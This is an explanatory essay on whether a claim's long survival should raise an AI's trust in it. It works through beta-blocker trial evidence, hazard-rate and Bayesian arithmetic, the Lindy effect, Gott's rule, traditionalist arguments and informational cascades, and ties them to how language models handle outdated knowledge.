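# Should an AI trust a belief more because it has survived longer?

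## What it means for a belief to survive

A belief survives for as long as people go on accepting or repeating it, whether or not anyone has tested it. False beliefs can last, and true ones can be forgotten. People have long disagreed about whether survival counts in a belief's favour. The question matters in practice for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from text written over many decades and often have to choose between an old claim and a newer one that contradicts it.

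Beta-blockers are drugs that dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a cornerstone of treatment after a heart attack for nearly half a century. Suppose a language model has absorbed that claim from its training text, and a user gives it the report of the REBOOT trial, whose results the European Society of Cardiology (2025) announced on 30 August 2025. Researchers at 109 centres in Spain and Italy randomly assigned 8,505 heart-attack patients to take a beta-blocker or go without. All the patients had hearts that still pumped fairly well, with an ejection fraction (the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves it with each beat) above 40%. Over a median of 3.7 years, deaths, repeat heart attacks and admissions for heart failure came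 to 22.5 per 1,000 patient-years with the drug and 21.7 without it. The estimated ratio of the first rate to the second was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.22, so a benefit much above 11% is unlikely.

The model cannot just replace the old claim with its opposite, because the other recent evidence is mixed. A pair of trials in Norway and Denmark, which Zhao and colleagues review, found fewer bad outcomes with the drug (14.2% of patients against 16.3%). *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) then pooled five trials, with 17,801 patients whose ejection fraction was at least 50%, and found almost no difference (8.1% against 8.3%). For the smaller group with an ejection fraction between 40% and 49%, another pooled analysis found that the rate of bad outcomes was about a quarter lower with the drug. So the old claim looks wrong for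 most of these patients and may be right for some. How much extra weight should the model give the claim because doctors have believed it for fifty years?

A model that reads new evidence may still not use it properly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models old medical recommendations with the updated guideline text. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but worked it fully into its advice in only 77.9%.

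### Four ways to measure survival

"This claim has survived for fifty years" can mean at least four things.

- Fifty years have passed since someone first stated it. This is often the easiest figure to find, and it can mislead badly. Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun in the third century BC, and for most of the next eighteen centuries hardly anyone agreed with him.
- People in the relevant field have generally accepted it for fifty years. This is the sense in which the beta-blocker claim is old.
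- People have repeated it a great many times over fifty years, in guidelines, textbooks, lectures and web pages. Most of these repetitions derive from one another. A textbook author who copies the claim from an earlier textbook has not examined a single new patient.
- It has passed serious tests during those fifty years. A serious test is one that the claim would probably have failed had it been false.

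A belief can be held and repeated for decades with few new relevant tests. The British Cardiovascular Society's *B-blockers in patients post MI with preserved EF* reports that the evidence for beta-blockers comes largely from studies more than forty years old, and that until recently "no robust data were available to challenge these practices". Someone who hears that this belief has lasted fifty years may well assume, wrongly, that it was being checked all that time.

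Daily use was a weak test of these drugs, even though millions of patients took them under a doctor's supervision, because routine practice would probably have looked much the same whether they worked or not. In the pooled trials, about eight patients in a hundred had a bad outcome over three and a half years, with or without the drug. If the drug had cut that risk by 15%, about one more patient in a hundred would have avoided a bad outcome, and no doctor could notice that without a comparison group.

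### Facts that change and facts that stay fixed

Age also means different things for different kinds of claim. A claim about who holds an office can be true when someone writes it down and become false later, because the fact itself changes. Whether a given drug lowers the death rate in a given kind of patient is fixed, and only the evidence about it changes, so if a claim about the drug's effect is false now, it was always false.

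Language model researchers make the same distinction. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) call the two kinds mutable and immutable facts. They found that six models differed in their confidence, internal representations and response to updates depending on the kind of fact. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) treat recall of a changing fact as using the date in the question to choose the right one of several stored answers.

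The beta-blocker claim shows that it can be hard to tell a fixed fact from a claim that can become outdated. Whether "Beta-blockers help after a heart attack" is true may depend on when the patient was treated, though the sentence reads like a fixed fact. Zhao and colleagues explain that the early trials took place before hospitals routinely reopened blocked arteries. Survivors then often had large areas of dead heart muscle and were prone to dangerous heart rhythms, which the drugs protect against. Promptly reopening the artery leaves much less damage, so a beta-blocker has much less to prevent. The claim that the drugs helped patients who received the care of 1980 may be true, and if so it will stay true. The claim that they help patients who receive today's care is about different people, and its reputation comes from the older claim. Stating the conditions makes the claim a fixed fact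 again, but a model that has learned only the short sentence has no conditions to check.

For facts that change, a reasoner needs to know how long ago anyone last confirmed a claim, as well as how old the claim is. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) uses medical records as an example. If a patient's recorded blood pressure is 120/80, a new reading of 120/80 is a reinforcement, which confirms the old value and resets the time since confirmation. A reading of 145/95 is a supersession, which replaces the old value with a meaningfully different one. How long a record stays reliable depends on the kind of fact. A tumour mutation that a laboratory documented in 2021 can still guide treatment in 2025, while yesterday's blood pressure may already be out of date.

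*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives half-lives for web searches that range from 30 seconds for traffic and weather, through 15 hours for financial and news facts, to 22 days for "timeless" matters such as history and definitions. Because 22 days seems far too short for a definition, the figure makes sense only as an estimate of how fast web pages change, and an edit to a page is not evidence that the fact on it has changed.

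### Hazard rates and Bayes' rule

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something which has lasted until now ends. A claim ends when people drop it or replace it. Suppose the holder of some office has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year, however long they have served. If we last confirmed who held the office two years ago, the chance that the same person still holds it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If we confirmed it a week ago, the chance is about 99.8%. Because the hazard rate is constant, the chance depends only on the time since we last confirmed it, not on how long the person has served.

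A hazard can stay constant, rise with age or fall with age. Where a term limit applies, the hazard jumps as the limit approaches, so a long tenure becomes a reason to expect a change. In other cases the hazard falls with age, so whatever has lasted longer is less likely to end soon. Karhade models all three patterns with a Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes. The hazard is constant when the distribution's shape parameter is 1, rises with age when it is above 1 and falls with age when it is below 1.

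For an office-holder, a well-kept record changes when the world does, so the hazard of the record says a good deal about the truth. For a fixed fact the hazard describes only what people do. A medical claim that nobody ever drops may be true, or nobody may have looked. Telling these apart takes the other piece of mathematics, Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

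The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the observation is that people still accept the claim after forty years. In an invented example, a medical claim starts at even odds, and 90% of true claims of its kind last forty years. If 60% of false ones also last that long, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and survival raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 60%. In a field that tests its claims rigorously, perhaps only 10% of false ones would last that long. The ratio would then be 9, and survival would raise the probability to 90%.

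A new trial then gives a result five times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so its likelihood ratio is one fifth. In the lax field, the odds that the claim is true fall from 1.5 to 0.3, a probability of 23%. In the strict field, they fall from 9 to 1.8, or 64%, so the claim is still more likely true than not. The claim's age and the new trial are the same in both fields, but a false claim would have been more likely to last in the lax field because it would have faced less testing.

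The starting odds in this calculation must leave out any evidence that the belief's survival already reflects. Someone who sets a high starting probability for beta-blockers because of the early trials, and then raises it because doctors kept believing those trials, counts the evidence from those trials twice.

### Where an AI meets a claim's age

A language model keeps no dated list of its beliefs. Its *stored knowledge*, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without supplied documents, depends heavily on how often the training text mentioned a subject. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. In 16 of the models, from four families, a model's size and the amount of training text on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in how well it recalled the references. Frequency seems to affect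 recall more than storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models store rare facts at nearly the rate of popular ones but recall them directly much less often.

Training responds more directly to repetition than to the other three measures of survival. An old claim has usually had more time to be repeated than its replacement. This may explain a result in *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. When the question carried no date, 12 of them gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time, even for places whose change they had learned. The paper suggests the abundance of older text as one possible cause, but it did not measure the training data.

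A model's stored knowledge also ends at a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. This cutoff is not sharp. Anthropic's *Models overview* separates a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. In spring 2026 it listed these as January 2026 and August 2025 for the same model. REBOOT came out on 30 August 2025, so a model with those dates could have been trained on at most a few months of text about the trial, compared with decades of text that recommends the drugs.

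The published cutoff dates also don't always match what a model knows. *LLMLagBench* (2025) measured a boundary of September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, although OpenAI had declared July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the boundary from financial questions sorted by the month in which each answer became public. It fits a curve with a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau, to allow for knowledge that decreases gradually over several months.

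Models react to the dates on documents even when the dates carry no information. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added made-up publication dates to search results and asked seven models to rank them. The models moved passages with newer dates up the ranking, in one case by 95 places.

A document can also have several dates. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia page. For example, one version might name an ice hockey player's former team and the other his current team. The researchers then swapped the dates on which the two versions had supposedly been fetched, leaving the texts and their revision dates unchanged. Accuracy on questions about the later date fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five openly available models.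 Two leading commercial models showed only small effects.

Finally, many AI systems can consult a memory store, a database of facts from earlier work, usually with timestamps. Database designers have long distinguished valid time, when a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, when the system recorded it. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) applies this distinction to AI memory. A system that confuses the two may treat an entry as current because it was recorded this morning, even if the fact stopped being true last year.

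### Four positions

There are four broad views on how a claim's age should affect a reasoner's trust in it. The first is that survival is itself a good sign. Its modern defenders often cite the Lindy effect, the tendency of some kinds of things to have longer expected futures the longer they have already lasted. The second, held by defenders of tradition, is that settled beliefs, whether a society's or one's own, deserve some deference and should be discarded only for good reasons. The third is that age counts for nothing, or even against a claim, because old claims date from times when people knew less. The fourth is that only the tests a claim has passed should count, so years in which nobody checked it add no support.

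## The Lindy argument for trusting what has lasted

The Lindy effect takes its name from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to discuss how recent shows had done. The journalist Albert Goldman described their theories in *The New Republic* in 1964. The "Lindy's Law" in his article was nearly the opposite of the modern one, since it held that the more exposure a comedian had already had, the shorter his future career would be. The comedians believed that a performer has a fixed stock of material, which a weekly television programme soon uses up. A performer who keeps to guest appearances and occasional specials can go on working into old age.

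The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot kept the name and reversed the law in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). He wrote that a person will, on average, produce as much again as they have produced so far. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (*Philosophies*, 2025) retells Mandelbrot's parable of a cemetery for poets and scholars who died young. Each monument carries half a book, half a column or half a tool, because each person died with half their promise unfulfilled.

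Mandelbrot's law concerned one person's output, which ends when the person dies. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, extended it in *Antifragile* (2012) to anything "nonperishable", such as a book, a technology or an idea. If a book has been in print for forty years, he expects it to stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, he then expects another fifty. He also writes that each year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy", but in his own example ten years raise it by only a quarter. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that Taleb's official claim is the weaker one that remaining life expectancy grows with age, and that it exactly equals age only in a special case.

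### Taleb's case for old ideas

Taleb gives his reasons in the essay *An expert named Lindy* (2020) and in his book *Skin in the Game*. He calls a thing fragile if shocks and disorder do it more harm than good. Time brings disorder, so anything old has already withstood a lot of it, which suggests that it can withstand more. Experts can impress one another and publicity can sell a bad book for a while, but neither can keep a fragile idea in circulation for centuries. Taleb therefore calls time the only effective judge of ideas, books and theories.

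Taleb holds that survival tests an idea only if the people who rely on it suffer when it fails, a condition he calls "skin in the game". In a talk on *Skin in the Game*, Taleb (2019) said that pilots must be real experts because the bad ones die. Restaurants, by contrast, win prizes from journalists and other restaurateurs, and by his account most of the winners closed. Without contact with reality, he writes in the essay, things may "survive for no reason for a while". He thinks science works because its ideas face reality and nobody protects them from failure. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances when scientists try to refute its theories. Taleb adds that the longer an idea has gone unrefuted, the longer it can be expected to last.

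Taleb's boldest claims are about human nature. He estimates that a grandmother's advice works about 90% of the time, but gives no data for this. He puts the figure for what psychologists and behavioural scientists write at less than 10%. Here he cites a project that repeated a hundred psychology studies and reproduced 39, and he guesses that fewer than ten would hold outside the laboratory. In *Opacity*, his online notebook, he suspects that any psychological finding the classical authors did not anticipate will fail to replicate or to generalise. He reasons that the ancients lacked modern physics but could observe people as well as we can. He traces loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, to a line in Livy about people feeling good things less intensely than bad.

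These matches are weak evidence, because Taleb starts from the modern finding and looks for an ancient saying that fits it. Classical literature is large enough to contain one for almost any finding. Some ancient theories of human nature also failed, including the doctrine of the four humours, which explained temperament by the balance of bodily fluids and lasted about two thousand years. A fair test would draw ancient claims about the mind at random and count how many hold up.

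### When remaining life grows with age

The strict form of the law holds when lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, which Taleb (2011), in *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, assumes for nonperishable things. In this distribution the share of things that reach a given age falls as a fixed power of that age. For something that has already reached age k, the chance of reaching a later age t is

(k / t)^c

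where c, the tail exponent, sets how quickly the chances shrink. The hazard rate at age t is c / t, so it halves each time the age doubles. To find the expected remaining life, we add up the chances of still being there at every later moment, which means taking the area under this curve from k onwards:

∫ (k / t)^c dt, from t = k to infinity, = k / (c − 1)

The area is finite only if c is above 1. The expected remaining life equals the present age when c = 2, half the present age when c = 3, and twice the present age when c = 1.5.

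If people have accepted a claim for forty years in a field where c = 2, its hazard is 2/40, or 5% a year, and its expected remaining life is forty years. A few extremely durable claims pull that average well above what is typical. The chance that the claim lasts another forty years is only (40/80)², or 25%, and half of all such claims will no longer be accepted after about 17 years.

One could instead define the law by the median, so that a forty-year-old claim has an even chance of lasting forty more years. Iddo Eliazar showed in 2017 that if either the mean or the median remaining life is a fixed proportion of age, lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution. For the median remaining life to equal the age, the exponent c has to be 1, which makes the mean infinite. As Ord notes, the two versions are therefore incompatible, so anyone who says that old things can expect to last as long again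 has to choose between them.

### Survivors need not have grown sturdier

Taleb describes nonperishable things as "aging" in reverse, which suggests that they get tougher over time. Ord shows that the same pattern can appear even when nothing gets tougher. Suppose 500 claims each have a constant 20% chance of being dropped each year, and another 500 each have a constant 1% chance. The average chance of being dropped in the first year is 10.5%. After twenty years, about 6 claims from the first group and 409 from the second remain, and the average chance of being dropped in the next year is only 1.3%. No claim has become sturdier, but most of the flimsy ones have gone, so a survivor is very probably one that was sturdy from the start.

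If the hazard rates are spread over a continuous range, the result is close to the Pareto law. Suppose the rates λ follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, a standard family of curves for positive quantities. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Before any time has passed, the probability density of λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ).
2. A claim with hazard rate λ lasts t years with probability e^(−λt). Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the two, which gives λ^(α−1) × e^(−(β+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with β + t in place of β, so high rates have become less probable.
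3. A claim with a constant rate λ has an expected remaining life of 1/λ. Averaging 1/λ over the new distribution gives (β + t) / (α − 1), provided α is above 1.

With α = 2 and β = 10 years, a new claim has an expected life of 10 years, and one that has lasted 40 years has an expected 50 years left. Over those 40 years, the average hazard falls from 20% a year to 4%. Ord's own example spreads the hazard rates evenly between zero and some maximum. The chance of lasting to age t then falls roughly as 1/t, so the median version of the law holds in the long run.

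A radioactive atom, for example, never ages, so its chance of decaying in the next minute is always the same. But if we don't know which isotope we have, every minute without a decay makes it more likely to be a long-lived one, even though the atom itself hasn't changed. Taleb allows for this in *Antifragile*, where he remarks that the technologies prone to ageing are already dead, but he still treats long life as a sign that the thing itself is robust. Ord shows that the Lindy effect can appear even among things that are wearing out, as long as each one's hazard grows no faster than a power of its age. Human death rates rise exponentially in later life, which is too fast for the effect to appear.

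Inferring a claim's sturdiness from its age has two limits. First, the effect fades unless some of the hazard rates are close to zero. In the example with two groups, the average hazard can never fall below 1% a year, so once the flimsy claims have gone, we learn almost nothing from further age. Second, age is useful only because we can't see the rates, and someone who already knew how sturdy a claim was would learn nothing more from how long it had lasted.

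### Gott's rule and Caves's objection

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that seems to need no knowledge of hazard rates. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past if he was at the start of that middle half, and a third as long if he was at the end. He therefore gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later, and he published the method in *Nature* in 1993.

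The rule predicts with 95% confidence that something will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already has. It also implies that the chance of lasting at least another Y times the present age is 1 / (1 + Y), which is the Pareto law with c = 1. Gott tested the rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on the day his article appeared. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the predicted ranges.

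In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) set out to find the mistake in this kind of universal rule, which he thought had to be wrong. He started with cases where we know the answer. For a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday, the rule gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

Caves found two errors in Gott's argument. First, Gott moves from a statement about where his visit falls within a known lifetime to one about an unknown lifetime. That step needs Bayes' rule and a prior, an expectation about how long such things last. Second, Gott overlooks the information in finding the Wall standing at all, since a moment picked at random from history would almost certainly fall before it went up or after it came down. When Caves includes those other moments, Gott's probabilities hold for an observer who finds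 the thing in progress and has no idea how old it is. An observer who knows its age should take their prior, rule out every lifetime shorter than that age, and scale up the rest in proportion. Gott's predictions then follow only if the prior contains no typical time scale.

Most things have a typical lifespan. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gives it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves instead assumed a constant risk of closing, with an average life of 60 years, about a human lifetime, and got 13%. As a compromise, he let the risk fall slowly with age and got 31%. He thought Gott's predictions looked successful mainly because the ranges were so wide. For example, the rule predicted that the musical *Cats* would run for between 100 more days and 415 more years. To test Gott's confidence, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department.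 For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age.

Ord's analysis explains why such a rule can look better than it is. If we estimate in every year of every person's life that their remaining life will equal their present age, exactly half the estimates will be too high and half too low, but individual estimates will often be wildly wrong. Scientific claims have time scales, as human lives do, such as the years it takes to organise a large trial or for one generation of researchers to replace another. An estimate of how long a claim will last should therefore start from the record of similar claims in its field.

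### From lasting to being true

These formulas contain no term for truth. At most, they predict that people will go on accepting a claim. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* describes the law as a way to judge how likely a theory is to persist or disappear, not as a tool for choosing between theories or refuting them. But it also discusses the philosopher Emanuele Antonelli, who wrote in 2022 that ideas which have been around for much longer and are still relevant "are more true". The article calls this probably the strongest reading of the law as a principle about knowledge.

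The obvious objection is that old and dominant theories have been overturned, as the theory of an Earth-centred universe was. The article answers that these were low-probability events. Farnam Street (2012), a website about decision-making, similarly argues that the decline of newspapers and landline telephones doesn't refute the law, because the law is about life expectancy rather than single cases. That is fair, but single cases can't confirm the law either. Only a count of many claims, including the ones people dropped, could show whether a field follows it. The article offers no such count, and even a perfect one would show only how long claims last.

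The Lindy argument supports trusting older claims only if people in the field drop false claims at a higher rate than true ones. Suppose they drop 1% of true claims and 5% of false ones each year. After forty years, 67% of the true claims remain and 13% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.2, so survival raises a claim's probability of being true from 50% to 84%. In another field, false claims might be more comfortable to believe, so that people drop 3% of true claims and 2% of false ones each year. After forty years, 30% of the true claims remain and 45% of the false ones, so survival lowers the probability from 50% to 40%. Both fields show a Lindy effect because both contain claims with different hazard rates, so the effect alone doesn't show whether long survival is evidence for or against a claim's truth.

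Taleb's idea of skin in the game is the best available reason to expect the first kind of field. The premise is strongest when people act on a belief often and a mistake hurts them quickly, in a way they can trace back to the belief. If a village has eaten a certain mushroom for three hundred years, the belief that it is safe to eat is very probably true, at least for sudden poisoning. But the villagers could easily miss a slow poison that causes cancer decades later.

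Even in that village, survival gives much less support to the belief that a mushroom is deadly. If the villagers wrongly believe this about a harmless mushroom, nobody eats it and nobody finds out. They miss a few meals, and the mistake can last for ever. Taleb concedes the general point in his essay. He writes that an idea with skin in the game "is not in the truth game, but in the harm game", and that superstitions have lasted for centuries because they led people to act in protective ways. A belief's survival is therefore much better evidence that acting on it has not ruined people than that it is true.

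In many fields the premise fails outright. When a drug does nothing, the patient suffers and the doctor who believes in it does not, and, as with beta-blockers, neither may be able to tell that it doesn't work. Some beliefs last because they attract new followers. Athenarium's *The intellectual yet idiot* gives religious cults and pyramid schemes as examples. A practice can also outlive the theory behind it. The *Philosophies* article cites a history of blood testing which reports that doctors gave up the theory of humours but revived bloodletting for new reasons in the twentieth century. The practice's long survival was therefore not evidence for the theory that had justified it for most of that time. And a person who copies a claim into another textbook or web page risks almost nothing if it is wrong, so most of the repetition that language models learn from is survival without skin in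 the game, which carries no weight in Taleb's own argument.

Even where the premise holds, further survival eventually adds almost no support, for the reason Ord's mixtures illustrate. Some false claims are easier to catch than others. Suppose that people drop the easily caught half of a field's false claims at 20% a year, and the other half at 1% a year, the same rate as the true ones. After twenty years nearly all the easy errors are gone, the likelihood ratio is almost 2, and a claim that began at even odds has risen to about 66%. It can never pass 67%, because the field has no way to expose the false claims that remain. Only a new kind of test that can catch errors the old ones missed would raise it further.

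## Deference to tradition and to one's own settled beliefs

Taleb trusts old ideas because they have withstood a lot of disorder. Defenders of tradition argue instead that an old belief may contain more knowledge than any one person could gather. The classic statement is by the Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke, who wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) against people who wanted to rebuild society from first principles. Burke was afraid to leave people to their "own private stock of reason", because he suspected that each person's stock was small. He thought they would do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He used "prejudice" approvingly, to mean a judgement that people inherit and hold without working out the reasons for it. *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract* reprints the longer passage, in which he writes that his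 countrymen cherish their prejudices more "the longer they have lasted".

In *Due Process Traditionalism* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes this argument from a later one by the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his account, Burke trusts a tradition because so many people have agreed to it, while Hayek trusts it because groups with worse customs did less well. In a 1983 lecture, Hayek said that property rights spread because groups that had them grew faster than others, not because anyone understood their effects. The idea grew out of his earlier work on prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

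In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in Colombia prepare bitter manioc, a staple root crop in the Amazon that releases cyanide. They make it safe by scraping, grating, washing, boiling and waiting, which takes days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so someone might well decide that the other steps are unnecessary. But skipping them can cause slow poisoning that takes years to show. A tradition can therefore protect people even from a danger that no individual would notice. It preserves knowledge of what to do, but the cooks' explanation of why they do it could still be wrong.

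Sunstein thinks that anyone who uses Hayek's argument has to explain how bad customs disappear and by what standard the surviving ones are good. In biology, natural selection removes bad traits, and the standard is reproduction. If the standard for customs is the growth of the group, a false belief can meet it, for instance by making people fight harder or have more children.

### Chesterton's fence

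The English essayist G. K. Chesterton gave a rule for respecting tradition in *The Thing* (1929). *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022) places the rule at the start of the essay "The Drift from Domesticity". In Chesterton's example, a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think. Once he can say what the fence is for, he may be allowed to destroy it.

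This puts a modest burden of proof on the person who wants the change. The reformer has to find out what the fence is for, and after that its age is no further reason to keep it. Similarly, someone who wants to change a belief has to find out why people came to hold it. Critics of routine beta-blockers can do this by pointing to the early trials, whose patients did not get today's treatment.

The rule works badly when nobody can discover how a belief arose, because it then protects the belief forever. It also suits actions better than beliefs. Removing a fence may let a bull out, but someone who doubts a claim can go back to believing it a minute later without harm. A person can also leave a fence standing while thinking it is probably useless.

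### A jury spread over centuries

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a result that gives Burke's argument a precise form. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, independently of the others. According to the *Condorcet jury theorem*, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that political philosophers use theorems of this kind to defend democracy. The group's members could also live in different centuries and each examine the same claim. The tradition is then their majority verdict so far.

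Take 101 judges who are each right 55% of the time, so only a little better than a coin toss. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. Adding this up for every k from 51 to 101 gives 84%. On average about 55.5 judges are right, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority goes wrong only when the count falls about one standard deviation below its average. For 500 judges, Spiekermann and Goodin (2011), in *Courts of Many Minds*, give a figure of 98.6%.

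The theorem also implies that when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a shared bias makes each judge right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 judges will be wrong 84% of the time. Condorcet blamed such errors on the voters' "prejudices". Sunstein notes the irony that Burke used the same word for the beliefs he wanted people to trust.

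Sunstein also suggests that earlier generations may have voted on a different question. Suppose a country has always let married couples decide how many children to have, and in 2050 it sets a limit of three. Earlier generations endorsed the old freedom under the conditions of their time, so if overpopulation has since become a serious problem, they never voted on the question the country now faces. Similarly, a doctor who endorsed beta-blockers in 1980 was judging their effect on a different kind of patient from today's.

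### When later judges copy earlier ones

Most people who hold a traditional belief got it from somebody else. The legal scholar Vermeule (2007) points out in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason* that if a group has ten voters and nine of them copy a leader, only one vote counts. He calls the general problem the Burkean paradox. People who follow a tradition because it contains the wisdom of others add none of their own, so the more people take Burke's advice, the less the tradition is worth as evidence.

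In 2020, for example, Chief Justice John Roberts of the US Supreme Court voted to strike down a Louisiana abortion law because the Court had struck down a similar Texas law in 2016. He had dissented in the Texas case and still thought it was wrongly decided, but he followed it as precedent and quoted Burke on the "private stock of reason". Ius et Iustitium's *True and False Humility* (2020) objects that Burke's argument undermines itself if the first decision binds all later judges. A count of votes would include Roberts's as support for the precedent, although he thought it was wrong.

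Deference to age also doesn't settle which old belief or practice to defer to. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overruled its abortion precedents, the oldest of which was nearly fifty years old, in favour of what it saw as a much longer tradition. Sunstein (2024), in *Dobbs and the Travails of Due Process Traditionalism*, also finds Burkean arguments in that opinion.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simple model to work out how much information a long run of agreement can contain if people copy. In the model, people decide one after another whether to accept something. Each person has a private clue, which points the right way with probability p. Each can see what all the earlier people decided, but not their clues. Everyone reasons correctly and wants to be right.

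1. The first person follows her own clue.
2. The second person can tell from her decision what her clue was. If his own clue agrees with it, he decides the same way. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
3. If both of them accepted, the third person should accept whatever her own clue indicates, because their two decisions outweigh it. Her decision therefore reveals nothing about her clue. That puts the fourth person in the same position as the third, and so on for everyone who follows.

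Two rejections likewise lead everyone afterwards to reject. If the first two people decide differently, their clues cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The economists call the run of copying an *informational cascade*. When p is 55%, the first two decisions set one off three times in four, and the chance that none has started after ten people is below 0.1%. On average, fewer than three people decide before the copying begins. The chance that the cascade settles on the right answer is

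p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which comes to about 57% when p is 55%. The table compares cascades with independent majorities.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 3 independent judges is right | Majority of 101 independent judges is right | Cascade of any length is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% | 57% |
| 60% | 65% | 98% | 63% |
| 70% | 78% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | over 99.9% | 86% |

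If a tradition began in this way, a thousand years of agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the majority verdict of three people who thought for themselves. If each person has a 55% chance of being right, the tradition's likelihood ratio is about 1.3, compared with more than 5 for the majority of 101 independent judges. Complete agreement should arouse suspicion, because about 45 of those 101 judges should get the answer wrong. Spiekermann and Goodin similarly point out that in an election, independent voters who are right 51% of the time will probably produce a correct but very close result, while a misleading opinion leader can produce a landslide for the wrong answer.

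Sunstein considers a good reply from defenders of tradition. Cascades rest on so little information that a small amount of public evidence can break them, as when people stop buying a false cure for the common cold once they learn that it doesn't work. A belief that has lasted for centuries, on this view, must therefore rest on more than a cascade. Sunstein answers that people may hide their doubts to protect their reputations, and may never get a clear sign that a practice is bad. Vermeule adds that courts are especially prone to lasting cascades. The US Supreme Court normally declines cases on which all the lower courts agree, so a mistake they all share may never reach it. Medicine has the same weakness wherever nobody will pay for a trial of a treatment that every doctor already uses. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*,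 a review of thirty years of research, that cascades can block learning completely.

### What restores independence

Real traditions fall between the jury and the cascade. Vermeule argues that discussion alone does no harm, because a person can listen to an argument and still make up their own mind. The harm comes when someone would have voted the same way as an earlier voter no matter how that person had voted.

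Some independence also returns if people defer only partly to their predecessors, or if a few ignore them completely. Spiekermann and Goodin model both cases. Suppose 1,010 people have judged a claim over the centuries, and one in ten judged it independently, with the usual 55% accuracy. A reader who can identify those 101 people and counts only their votes will be right 84% of the time. Even a reader who can't identify them can learn from the number of dissents, because the copiers never dissent. The reader should expect about 45 dissents if the tradition is right and about 56 if it is wrong. Vermeule notes that overconfident people are useful here, since they act on their own information when it would be more sensible to follow the crowd.

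A more effective remedy is to pass on the evidence along with the decision. In the 1992 model, if people can see the earlier clues, contrary clues accumulate and eventually overturn a mistake. For a medical belief, the clues are the trial data, and the decisions are the guidelines and textbooks that recommend the treatment. A language model that has read a recommendation ten thousand times may have seen very little of the data behind it.

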